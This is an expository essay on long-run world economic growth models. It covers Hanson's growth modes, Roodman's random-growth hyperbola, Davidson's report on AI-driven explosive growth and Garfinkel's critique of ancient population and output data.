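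Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* draws a much milder conclusion from the same three eras. It extends the sequence to "double-digit growth", with a doubling time measured in years. Growth of 10% a year would be about twice the rate in the last half of the twentieth century, a far smaller increase than farming or industry brought.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson estimated it by supposing that industry will multiply output by about as much as an earlier mode did. The sum model then puts the end of the industrial mode in 1963, 2032 or 2066, or in 2162 if the mode lasts for as many doublings as brain growth. The CES model gives 1976 or 1996, and only the comparison with brain growth gives a future date, 2072. Counting the doublings of the industrial term alone, and only while it is the largest, moves the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson's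 *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also from June 1998, puts the transition about a century and a half ahead, based on the supply of and demand for investment capital. Finney wondered in 2004 how Hanson could doubt in one place that any single technology would quickly bring on very fast growth, and predict it in another.

The CES model also describes how sudden the change would be. A transition with industry's low power still takes 67 doublings of the new mode to go from 10% to 90% of the final growth rate, but at 2.3 weeks each, these take only three years. The transition can therefore be sudden in time even if it looks gradual when growth rate is plotted against output. In Hanson's 2004 example, the world economy grows by 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Growth passes through every intermediate rate, but it reaches the rate that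 would double the economy in one year only about fourteen months after the rate that would double it in four.

### A prediction interval from three or four speed-ups

Hanson listed sample values and gave no interval around them. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not part of the paper. It treats the speed-ups as a random sample from a normal distribution and asks where the next one should fall with 95% probability:

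mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past speed-ups, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating s from a few values. With three values t is 4.30, compared with 1.96 for a large sample.

For the CES model, the speed-ups are 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 halvings of the doubling time. Their mean is 7.47 and their standard deviation is 0.38, so the interval is 7.47 ± 1.88, or 5.59 to 9.35 halvings. The current doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Halving it 5.59 times gives 48 days, and halving it 9.35 times gives 3.5 days.

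For the sum, the speed-ups are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9. The mean is 5.28, the standard deviation is 2.88, t is 3.18, and the interval runs from −4.99 to 15.54. Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, this puts the next doubling time between just under three hours and 476 years. Negative values mean that the next mode is slower than the present one, which has a probability of about 10% under these assumptions.

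Small changes to the list of speed-ups have large effects:

| Speed-ups | Current doubling time | Middle estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CES model: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | 6.3 years | 13 days | 3.5 to 48 days |
| The same without animal brains: 7.9, 7.2 | 6.3 years | 12 days | 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| CES model, but with industry at 15 years: 7.3, 7.9, 5.9 | 15 years | 6 weeks | 1.2 days to 3.9 years |
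| Sum: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | 15 years | 4.6 months | 2.8 hours to 476 years |

Three values cannot show whether speed-ups are normally distributed, and the ends of the interval depend almost entirely on that assumption. The values are also not independent, because each speed-up starts from the doubling time at which the previous one ended. If the true doubling time under farming were twice the fitted one, the speed-up to farming would fall by 1 and the speed-up to industry would rise by 1. The figures for hunting and farming therefore cancel out when the three speed-ups are added, so the mean speed-up in the CES model depends only on the doubling times for brains (34 million years) and industry (6.3 years). The hunting and farming figures affect the width of the interval but not its centre.

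The calculation also treats every fitted doubling time as exact and assumes that a new mode will follow industry.

### The hindcast from 1900

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the next hundred years. The sum model predicted that output would increase 35-fold, close to the 37-fold increase in De Long's series, while the CES model predicted only a 22-fold increase.

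The sum's forecast is better than it may look. If growth had merely continued at its 1875 to 1900 rate, output would have risen 14-fold, so the model correctly predicted a further large acceleration, with only five observations between 1750 and 1900. Some luck must be involved. De Long's allowance for new goods also accounts for about half of the 37-fold rise, though it raised the pre-1900 growth to which the model was fitted as well.

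The CES model fell short mainly because it put the crossover to industry in 2060, while the full data put it in 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time hardly changed, from 6.4 years with the earlier data to 6.3 with all of it. Hanson concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than estimates of growth rates. A century of new data moved the crossover by forty years, which is good evidence that timing estimates are unreliable. The evidence that growth-rate estimates are reliable is weaker. The two estimates of the final rate agree, but no observation has confirmed either, and even the fastest five-year stretches of the century in De Long's series had a doubling time of 12 years. The estimates may agree only because they extrapolate the same formula from much of the same data.

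It is also odd that the hindcast favoured the sum, while Hanson preferred the CES model and took the headline forecast from it.

### Industry's own doubling time

In March 2000 Finney doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, and thought 15 or 58 years more reasonable. Hanson replied that growth is only half its final rate in the middle of the transition, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was consistent with the model. The average over that period is consistent, but the model also requires growth to rise from decade to decade. This can be checked by putting the fitted constants into the formula for the growth rate. The table compares the results with De Long's series, whose figure for 2000 was a projection, and with the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019 in Roodman's data.

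| Period | Recorded doubling time (years) | CES model (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| 1960–1970 | 12.1 | 17.2 |
| 1970–1980 | 15.8 | 16.1 |
| 1980–1990 | 18.2 | 15.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 17.4 | 14.3 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 13.2 |

The recorded doubling time lengthened after the 1960s, while the model's kept shortening. The two match over the whole half century because the model grew too slowly at first and too fast later. Most of this slowdown was already in the series when Hanson fitted it. It hardly shows in a fit to levels but is obvious in the growth rates, as with world population in the 1970s.

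The CES model implies that output should have grown 2.7-fold from 2000 to 2019, but it only doubled. This comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the recorded figure makes no allowance for new goods. Adding De Long's 0.7 percentage points a year would shorten the recorded doubling time to about 16 years and raise growth to 2.3-fold, still well below the model's figure. The sum implies growth of about 2.4-fold, which is closer but also too high. More recent estimates fit neither model any better, with the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) putting the recent pace at one doubling every 20 to 25 years.

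The doubling time has so far shown no sign of approaching 6.3 years, though two disappointing decades cannot refute a transition that is supposed to last more than four centuries, and growth might still pick up. The two-week forecast uses the 6.3-year figure twice, as the starting point and in calculating the speed-up from farming. Using the observed 15 years in both places raises the middle estimate to six weeks and extends the interval to almost four years.

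### Which transitions count

The argument now rests mostly on the regularity of the speed-ups, which Hanson in 2004 called "remarkably consistent". Whether they are consistent depends on which changes are counted. Hanson left out language, fire, writing, cities, printing and electricity because none of them lastingly changed the growth rate. That rule is reasonable, but applying it means judging in hindsight from a record with very few early data points. It also selects for large speed-ups, since a small one would be hard to tell from noise or from the tail of a gradual transition. This happened to the term that doubled every 58 years, which the CES model absorbed.

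Animal brains are the most doubtful entry. Hanson conceded that brain growth "isn't directly comparable", because it is not obviously growth in output, but argued that an economy had to wait for a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain. This explains why brain growth came before the economy, but not why the ratio between the growth of the largest brain and that of the human population should resemble the ratio between the growth of farming and that of industry. Without brain growth, only two speed-ups remain, and the interval for the next mode's doubling time runs from an hour and a half to seven years.

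The 2004 essay went further back and included the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years. Brains grew about 300 times faster, a speed-up of 8.2. Adding this value to the three from the CES model narrows the interval to between 3.5 and 37 days. Data on galaxies should not make a forecast of economic growth more precise, so the interval clearly does not measure the right kind of uncertainty. In 2008, Hanson described both of these earlier eras as very speculative.

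The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a broader version of this objection in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Forecasters who reason from a reference class, a set of supposedly similar past cases, get different forecasts if they choose different classes. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". He would have grouped self-improving AI with the origin of life and the start of human design, which both changed how improvement happens, rather than with farming. He thought a student's record of finishing homework later than predicted, but before the deadline, supports a forecast about the next assignment because the past cases are many and similar. Hanson's transitions, he argued, are few and dissimilar. Hanson replied in the comments that he had offered much more than a projection from the last three jumps, and that Yudkowsky's own abstractions, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving",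 also needed a track record.

Karnofsky takes a position between them. He writes that there are no very strong reasons to think that growth modes follow any particular pattern, but that if they do, Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess. This seems fair for the claim that a much faster mode is possible, but it seems to put too much confidence in a doubling time of two weeks.

Hanson did suggest causes. In the paper, he proposes that a new mode may need an economy of some minimum size or density, which would explain why each mode grows through a similar number of doublings before the next begins. For the coming transition, his 2004 essay focuses on labour, which receives about 70% of world income. Machines able to do nearly all human work could multiply as fast as the economy needed them, so slow population growth would no longer limit output. Simple growth models then allow doubling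 times of a month or less, but they do not imply two weeks in particular. A reader of Hanson's blog quoted an earlier result of his in which machine intelligence raises growth to 45% a year, a doubling time of 18 months. That is about forty times as long as two weeks, and the model behind it at least specifies what would cause the growth.

The reader was commenting on *Testing My Growth Model*, where Hanson proposed tests of the theory. For the future, he predicted that within a century or so the economy should change, within five years, to doubling every month or faster. The reader thought this was not much of a prediction, since if growth took off in 2130, most people who had heard the forecast would be dead.

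Hanson tested his account against the past by predicting that hunting should have been one long mode, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, and that growth should have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago to nearly full farming speed 5,000 years ago. He cited as evidence archaeologists who trace modern behaviour back some 300,000 years, stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than anyone had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages.

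These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago. But they support a hyperbola or any other smooth curve equally well, so they are weak evidence for modes in particular. They also fit poorly with the published model, in which the move to farming was the sharp transition and took about 2,400 years. An acceleration spread over tens of thousands of years would need a power close to industry's 0.094, instead of the 2.4 Hanson estimated from the data.

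## Roodman's random-growth model of world output

David Roodman wanted a model in which shocks such as plagues and wars have lasting effects, which they do not have in Hanson's modes or the hyperbola of 1960, since both are smooth curves. He wrote his paper in June 2020, while working for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and posted it to arXiv in May 2026. His model treats world output since 10,000 BCE as one of many paths that history could have taken under the same rules. On another path, people might have invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, or never.

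### Reinvestment, depreciation and shocks

Let Y be world output in billions of 1990 dollars. Over a very short time dt, it changes by

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The term with s represents reinvestment. People put part of what they produce back into the things that make them productive, such as tools, schooling, children and research. Dividing this term by Y gives a growth rate of s × Y^B, the hyperbolic growth equation from the first section.

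Roodman gives an example of why B might be positive in a plain-language article published by Coefficient Giving. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Twice as many equally skilled workers with twice the equipment would make twice as much, and better technology doubles that again, so output rises to 4. The next generation can therefore reinvest four times as much. Each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase after the previous generation's fourfold one. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, regardless of output.

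The δ term is depreciation. Its fitted rate is only 0.003% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buildings and skills wear out far faster, but the rate could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run. Depreciation matters mainly for very small economies, because below a certain level of output it outweighs reinvestment and the economy shrinks.

The last term is the random shock. dW is a step in a random walk whose variance equals the time elapsed, and σ scales the shock. Because growth depends on the level of output, a shock that lowers output in one century also slows growth in later centuries.

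With the fitted constants, a typical one-year shock is about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE. Around 1300 it is 2%, which adds up to about 20% over a century and seems reasonable for an age of plagues. But at the output of 2019, it is 10%. In Roodman's data, yearly growth between 1950 and 2019 never fell below −0.7% or rose above 7.3%, so the model makes the modern economy far too erratic. Because the formula for the shocks contains B, it cannot adapt freely to the data, and Roodman warned that this might misstate how random history has been.

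### Why the likelihood is exact

Roodman chose that formula because it makes the equation solvable. For most equations of this kind, nobody has a formula for the probability of reaching a given level by a given date, and researchers have to approximate it by simulation. Here a change of variable is enough. If X = Y^(−B), the equation becomes

dX = (b × X + c) dt + √(2a × X) dW

where a, b and c are combinations of the original constants. The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and it is well known in finance as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Feller's solution gives the exact probability of any output in 1820, say, given the output in 1700. Roodman could therefore apply maximum likelihood directly, and he gave less weight to the more uncertain ancient figures.

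X falls as output rises, and output becomes infinite when X reaches zero. In Roodman's preferred fit, X was 0.00206 in 2019 and tends to fall by 0.0000723 a year. At that rate, X reaches zero after 28 years, which gives the model's best-known forecast that output becomes infinite in 2047.

In the simulations from the first section, the estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05 with maximum likelihood and 0.136 with least squares. Least squares also overestimated B by 0.019 on average, while maximum likelihood had almost no bias. Each simulated history had 36 observations spaced like the real ones, but Roodman discarded the histories in which output ended lower than it began.

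### Estimates from four samples

Roodman built a new output series instead of using De Long's. For most of history, it combines McEvedy and Jones's population figures with Maddison's income figures, starting from a subsistence income of $400 per person in 10,000 BCE. For years between Maddison's early dates, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. This assumption is probably wrong for the Black Death, because the series shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, while historians think survivors in Europe became richer. He left out De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods because quality and variety also improved before 1800, by an amount he could not measure.

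He fitted the model to four versions of the series:

| Start of data | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median year of infinite output (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | yearly | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9 years) |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14 years) |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8 years) |

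Roodman "mildly" prefers the last version. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. Using modern data at ten-year intervals reduces the influence of business cycles. Output tends to return to its trend after a slump, so in yearly data low output often comes just before fast growth. This pattern appears only in the modern part of the series, where output is high, and it lowers the estimate of B.

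The highest and lowest estimates of B differ by 0.20, four times the standard error of the preferred estimate. All four versions firmly reject exponential growth. In the preferred fit, the chance that output starting from its 2019 level never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made little difference.

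When simulations based on the longest series start at its beginning, in 1,000,000 BCE, the probability that humanity never takes off is 98%. World output was then about $50 million, below the $77 million at which reinvestment just balances depreciation in that fit, so most simulated economies shrink. Roodman offers two explanations for why humanity took off anyway. The model could be roughly right and humanity lucky, since only a lucky species could look back and do the calculation. The model could also be missing something important, and he says it surely is.

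He also checked whether errors in the ancient data could explain the result. When he cut the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, B fell to 0.49 and the median year moved to 2050. When he raised them by the same factors, B was 0.62 and the median year was 2043. So the forecast is not very sensitive to a smooth error in one direction, though Ben Garfinkel's objections to the old data, covered in the next section, go beyond this kind of error.

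Switching to De Long's series made a bigger difference. That series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own at the same year to compare them. B fell from 0.595 with Roodman's data to 0.517 with De Long's, and the median year moved from 2031 to 2022, which has since passed.

This comparison also provides a rough test of the forecast. Roodman's series put infinite output 31 years ahead when the data ended in 2000 and 28 years ahead when the data ended in 2019, so the predicted date came only three years closer in 19 years.

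### The nineteenth century and the slowdown

Actual world output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. In his article for Coefficient Giving, Roodman calls the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he has seen, though he suggests that this distinction is worth little. Matching actual output this closely is not a demanding test, because he chose the model's constants to fit that one path and the simulated histories vary enormously. One of the twenty he plotted takes off by 3000 BCE, while others still have not taken off by 5000 CE.

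In a harder test, Roodman refits the model to only the data before each observation, then finds the new observation's percentile in the predicted distribution. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no relation between neighbours. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the prediction from data up to 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model had by then been fitted to the earlier industrial growth. Observations since 1960 have been at low percentiles, especially the four from 1990 on.

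The preferred fit, which uses all the data, still has runs of errors in one direction. Its percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall steadily from 1960 to 2019. A test for serial correlation gives a p-value of 0.007, so such a pattern would rarely arise by chance if the model were right. The table below shows where the errors come from. Its last column is the growth rate that the fitted growth equation gives, without shocks, for output at the start of each period.

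| Period | Recorded growth per year | Growth rate in the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1950–1960 | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 6.0% |

Actual growth rose much faster than the equation allows and then stopped rising, while the equation's rate kept climbing and reached 7.1% by 2019, about twice the actual rate. On the model's middle path, output should have grown by two thirds between 2019 and 2026, compared with 21% to 27% at the recent pace from the previous section, a doubling every 20 to 25 years.

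A typical modern shock in the model is 10% a year, so a decade of disappointing growth is unsurprising. The slowdown is therefore weaker evidence against the model than it would be if the shocks were smaller.

Roodman also applied the model to world population, though he considers it less suitable for that. He estimated B at 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate, and the median year of infinite population was 2175. The model put the probability that population never becomes infinite at less than 1 in 10^80, even though population growth has been falling for half a century. Its near-certain prediction of infinite output deserves no more trust, because it comes from the same equation, in which growth must pick up again as long as B is positive.

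### A precise exponent and an uncertain doubling time

A standard error of 0.05 on B looks like a tight bound on future growth. But B only determines how each doubling time compares with the one before. At 0.552, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last, and the 95% interval for B, from 0.455 to 0.649, puts this figure between 64% and 73%. The length of the next doubling depends mainly on how fast output is growing now. Leaving out shocks and depreciation, and writing g for the present growth rate, the hyperbolic equation gives:

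next doubling time = (1 − 2^(−B)) / (B × g)

time until infinite output = 1 / (B × g)

| Present growth rate | B | Next doubling | Infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in the fitted equation | 0.455 | 8.5 years | in 31 years |
| 7% | 0.552 | 8.2 years | in 26 years |
| 7% | 0.649 | 8.0 years | in 22 years |
| 3.5%, as recorded | 0.455 | 17 years | in 63 years |
| 3.5% | 0.552 | 16 years | in 52 years |
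| 3.5% | 0.649 | 16 years | in 44 years |

If growth is 7%, moving B from one end of its 95% interval to the other changes the next doubling time by about half a year. Using the actual growth rate instead of the equation's makes the next doubling take twice as long. The standard error also assumes that growth is still hyperbolic. If growth is now exponential at 3.5% a year, the next doubling takes 20 years and output never becomes infinite.

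Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a similar correction in his 2021 report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. His "growth multiplier" model keeps the historical tendency of growth to accelerate but starts from the 3.5% average of the previous twenty years. This delays explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, by about 40 years. Judging from the growth record alone, Davidson gives this version more weight than Roodman's. That seems right, because starting a forecast from the wrong growth rate is an avoidable mistake. But if the slowdown since 1960 is only temporary, the correction goes too far.

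Another drawback of using a hyperbola to predict the next growth mode is that it contains no modes. Its doubling time falls continuously toward zero, so the curve gives no doubling time at which growth would settle. Starting from the fitted equation's 7% growth, the seventh doubling takes less than a year. The fifteenth takes 14 days, about the doubling time Hanson predicted, and output has grown 16,000-fold before it begins.

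### What infinite output could mean

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Johansen and Sornette took the infinity in their population curve as a sign of a coming change of regime. Roodman follows them, and thinks an infinity shows that a model has been extended to conditions where something it omits has become important.

He suggests three such omissions. The first is time. In the equation, every improvement spreads and takes effect instantly, which may be close enough when growth is 1% a year but probably not when it is 1% an hour. Real delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. The second is behaviour, since the equation fixes how much people reinvest, however strange their circumstances become. The third is nature, because the economy depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior, and production uses up resources.

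Roodman simulated the last of these in a model with several inputs. Natural resources started out plentiful and renewed at 0.1% a year, but production depleted them. This renewal initially brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. The takeoff then exhausted the resources, and output collapsed to almost nothing. Growth in such a model can therefore accelerate for millennia without becoming infinite, so the infinity in the simpler equation is not a good reason to reject every model of accelerating growth.

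Roodman concludes from this that the world economy is unstable and may explode, collapse or do some of both. The evidence for explosion is stronger, because the historical record shows growth accelerating over the long run, whereas the collapse comes from a simulation whose resource figures Roodman chose for illustration. He hopes the simulation is unrealistic.

Dismissing the prediction of infinite output also leaves the model's finite forecasts in place. The plain hyperbola in the Coefficient Giving article has output reaching $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level. No law of physics obviously rules that out, and people can check it. Davidson used the model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year, and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. In reply to the objection about infinity, he argues that every growth model applies only within limits,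 and that some models produce explosive growth without reaching infinity.

### Davidson's case against using the fit for this century

Davidson's main criticism, in his report for Open Philanthropy, is that the feedback loop between people and ideas in Kremer's model no longer works. He dates the break in developed countries to around 1880, when fertility began to fall as incomes rose. Higher output still leads to more machines and research, but no longer to more people, and in most growth models that isn't enough to keep growth accelerating. Davidson therefore thinks that Roodman's equation should not be used to forecast growth after 1900, and that the theory predicts its poor fit to recent decades.

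For modern growth, Davidson prefers semi-endogenous models, in which research produces new technology but ideas become harder to find. Steady growth then requires an ever larger number of researchers, which rich countries have had for about 80 years. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, so the models imply that growth in income per person will slow this century. Davidson gives a probability of about 75% that these models explain recent growth.

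Roodman's paper, which predates Davidson's report, contains a partial answer. If population growth drives income growth, US income growth should have slowed over the past two centuries, as population growth fell by three quarters. Instead, it stayed close to an average of 1.7% a year. Roodman therefore thinks it is hard to rule out that the industrial era's steady growth is a temporary, century-long departure from acceleration. His argument has some merit, but US population growth is a poor measure of the effort behind the country's technology, because a growing share of Americans went into research and the country also used ideas from abroad.

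Roodman also argues that growth can keep accelerating even as research gets harder. He calculates from US data for 1930–2015 that each 1% improvement in technology reduced by about 3% the amount that a given level of research spending added to technology. In his example economy, growth stays explosive unless this reduction exceeds 9%. But the example assumes that higher output also increases the population, which Davidson disputes.

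Davidson also found that most theories produce constant growth only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and he too regards both stagnation and explosive growth as possible. He thinks AI could restore the old feedback loop. If AI systems could replace human workers in production and research, more output could be used to build more of them, and they would produce more ideas. Growth models with this assumption typically predict explosive growth, even when research keeps getting harder.

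This makes Roodman's fit relevant to a world with such AI, but also means it cannot predict when that world will arrive. The 2043 date assumes that the loop has been working all along. There is also little reason to expect the new loop to have the old exponent, B, which comes from a history in which adding a worker meant raising a child for many years. Copying software is much quicker.

*How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the model to derive dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that would make world output grow by roughly 20% to 30% a year. But the author advises against using the model to predict AI, and considers it useful mainly for countering the claim that such a change would be unprecedented or inconsistent with history. Davidson makes the same limited use of the record. He answers the objection that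 30% growth is far outside anything observed by saying that the same was true of 0.3% growth in 1400 and of 3% in 1900.

Most economists are far more sceptical. In the largest survey Davidson found, all the experts thought it at least 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. The experts saw only twentieth-century growth rates, and the survey had no questions about AI. Davidson argues that explosive growth by 2100 is more than 10% likely, and his own estimate is about 30%. He gets the 10% by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth.

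## The Industrial Revolution and the quality of old data

Hanson describes the Industrial Revolution as a new growth mode overtaking an old one. Roodman describes it as a period of rapid and rather lucky growth under a single equation that had applied since 10,000 BC. The difference matters for forecasting because, if growth has always sped up as the economy got bigger, further growth should bring further acceleration. But if a particular change in the centuries around 1800 caused the acceleration, forecasters need a separate reason to expect another such change.

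Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, examined the case for a single curve in his 2020 review, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He tested what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, which says that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. In the growth equation, this means B is 1. For the hypothesis to hold, growth must have been accelerating for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, not just during it. Showing this requires old figures that are good enough to reveal such an acceleration. If Kremer's explanation is right, the main cause of the acceleration must have been that more people had more ideas.

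Garfinkel found very little support for any of this. He compared the hypothesis with a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or a new feedback loop started, and the economy moved from slow to fast growth within a few centuries. He leans towards the phase transition, but he mainly concludes that nobody knows much about growth before modern times.

### Where the ancient figures come from

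Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Coefficient Giving notes. For most other places and dates, scholars estimate how many people the land could support under a given form of farming. More than a dozen authors have published long population series since the 1930s, and their world totals rarely differ by more than 30%. Roodman attributes this agreement to authors copying or adjusting each other's figures, which makes it less reassuring.

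Most of the estimates for dates before AD 1 come from a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used its figures for 10,000 BC to 1900, De Long built his output series on Kremer's, and Hanson used De Long's. Roodman used the book directly. The fits described so far are therefore not independent evidence about early growth. Garfinkel traced Kremer's numbers between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

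The figures for still earlier dates are worse. The ecologist Edward Deevey estimated 1 million people in 300,000 BC by multiplying 85 million square kilometres of inhabited land by 0.012 people per square kilometre. Hanson preferred two newer estimates, including one of half a million people, which he entered at 750,000 BC. Roodman found that the calculation behind this estimate assumes 34.5 million square kilometres and 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million people, not half a million. He wrote to Kenneth Weiss, who had published the estimate, and Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error. If the density is the correct figure, more people were alive in 750,000 BC than in 10,000 BC, and the steady growth that Hanson fitted to the hunting era disappears.

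Hanson's other new estimate came from genetics. It measures the breeding population from which people today descend, not everyone alive at the time. A commenter on Garfinkel's review pointed out that this breeding population can shrink while the total population grows, for example when a farming tribe wipes out its neighbours.

HYDE, a population database made for climate research, gives error ranges for its estimates. Roodman converted these ranges into regression weights of 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the error as a fraction.

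| Year | Stated error | Weight in Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | ±100% | 0.33 |
| AD 1 | ±75% | 0.47 |
| 1700 | ±25% | 0.89 |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1.00 |
| 2000 | ±1% | 1.00 |

HYDE gives no confidence level for its ranges. Taken literally, the range for 10,000 BC includes a population of zero.

Estimates of output also need income per person, which is even harder to know. De Long's estimates, made before Maddison had published figures for the same dates, show income per person rising from $404 in AD 1 to $494 in 1000, then only to $512 by 1500. Maddison's show it falling from $467 to $453, then rising to $566. Maddison's figures are estimates too, so they don't prove De Long wrong, but the two economists disagree about when most of the growth happened.

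### How interpolation misleads a fit

Authors often fill the gaps between their estimates, and a regression treats the filled-in values as real ones. Suppose historians have two estimates for a population, 100 in one year and 200 a thousand years later, and someone adds a value for every century in between along a straight line (110, 120, 130 and so on). Growth per century then falls from 10% at the start to 5.3% at the end, and regressing growth rates on levels gives a B of exactly −1, with no error. Filling the gap with constant percentage growth would instead give a B of exactly 0, again with no error.

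The historians knew only that the population doubled in a thousand years, which gives one growth rate. The regression uses ten growth rates, so its stated precision is far too high, and its value of B depends entirely on how someone filled the gap.

HYDE fills in values to give evenly spaced figures for every region, which is useful for climate models. Roodman left these figures out of his fits because filled-in values add spurious information when modelling population. He still had to interpolate incomes between Maddison's early dates. De Long's regression for early incomes used a series that already contained filled-in values for 1800, 1850, 1875, 1920, 1925 and 1940.

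### Growth before 1700

Everyone agrees that growth has risen since 1700, so the two theories differ mainly in what they imply about earlier growth. A regression on the whole record does not help much in choosing between them. Garfinkel points out that a world with no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% a year afterwards would also give a B well above zero, even though its growth was never hyperbolic.

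Garfinkel therefore ran the regression on population data from 10,000 BC up to various cut-off dates. With data up to 1700, the interval for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. B did not become significantly greater than zero until the cut-off reached about 1750. When he gave longer time periods more weight, B was above zero for most cut-off dates, but this depended mostly on one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5000 BC. Without it, B was again indistinguishable from zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

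This is decent evidence against a B of 1, but weak evidence against smaller positive values. Random errors in old population figures push the estimate of B down, as Kremer noted, and these figures have large errors. The top of Garfinkel's interval is also close to the 0.56 that Roodman estimated for population.

One doubtful population estimate can change whether growth appears to have sped up at all before 1500. Kremer's series has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table changes only the AD 1 figure.

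| People in AD 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Doubling time, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million (half as many again) | 1,670 years | 2,030 years |
| 300 million (Johansen and Sornette) | 1,610 years | 2,980 years |

Growth accelerates with Kremer's figure and slows down with either of the others. All three figures are within HYDE's ±75% margin, or very nearly. Roodman's test for errors in the old data could not reveal this problem, because he raised or lowered all the early figures together.

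Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who defended continuous acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel, accepted this point. He had thought that growth after AD 1 must have been faster than before. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, which is far too much. But if it only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would have multiplied it by about 100, which is much more plausible. Christiano concluded that the data for this period are too noisy to support either side.

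### Radiocarbon dates and the spread of farming

Archaeologists also estimate early populations from radiocarbon dates. They date charcoal, human remains and other deposits from a region, count how many belong to each period, and correct for the loss of older material. The counts are a rough measure of how many people lived there.

Most of the graphs that Garfinkel collected show a short, very steep rise, after which the population in many cases stayed flat or fell. The archaeologists often attribute the rise to the start of intensive farming in that region. Over the few thousand years around each rise, the population grew at about the rate usually estimated for AD 1 to 1500. This fits badly with a B of 1, under which a world of 5 million people should grow at a fortieth of the rate of a world of 200 million. With Roodman's 0.55, it should grow at about an eighth of the rate.

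Choosing the few thousand years around a rise guarantees a high growth rate. Garfinkel also read the rates off published graphs and did no statistical analysis. Christiano objected that the supposed turning point is a different event in each region, and that "intensive farming" may just be the name researchers give to farming once population starts to rise. He found that simulated populations with continuous but random growth produce similar-looking spikes. He also distrusts the counts from periods when people were changing how they lived, because they then left different kinds of remains. Garfinkel gave a probability of about one third that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

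Roodman liked this part of the review best because it suggests that farming, like industry, brought separate accelerations in different regions. If so, both pictures could be partly right, since abrupt changes in many regions, spread over thousands of years, add up to a gradual acceleration in the world total.

### What would count as a better fit

In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero, so evidence against a B of 1 does not rule out explosive growth. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 is the more important hypothesis and that his review had confusingly mixed the two hypotheses.

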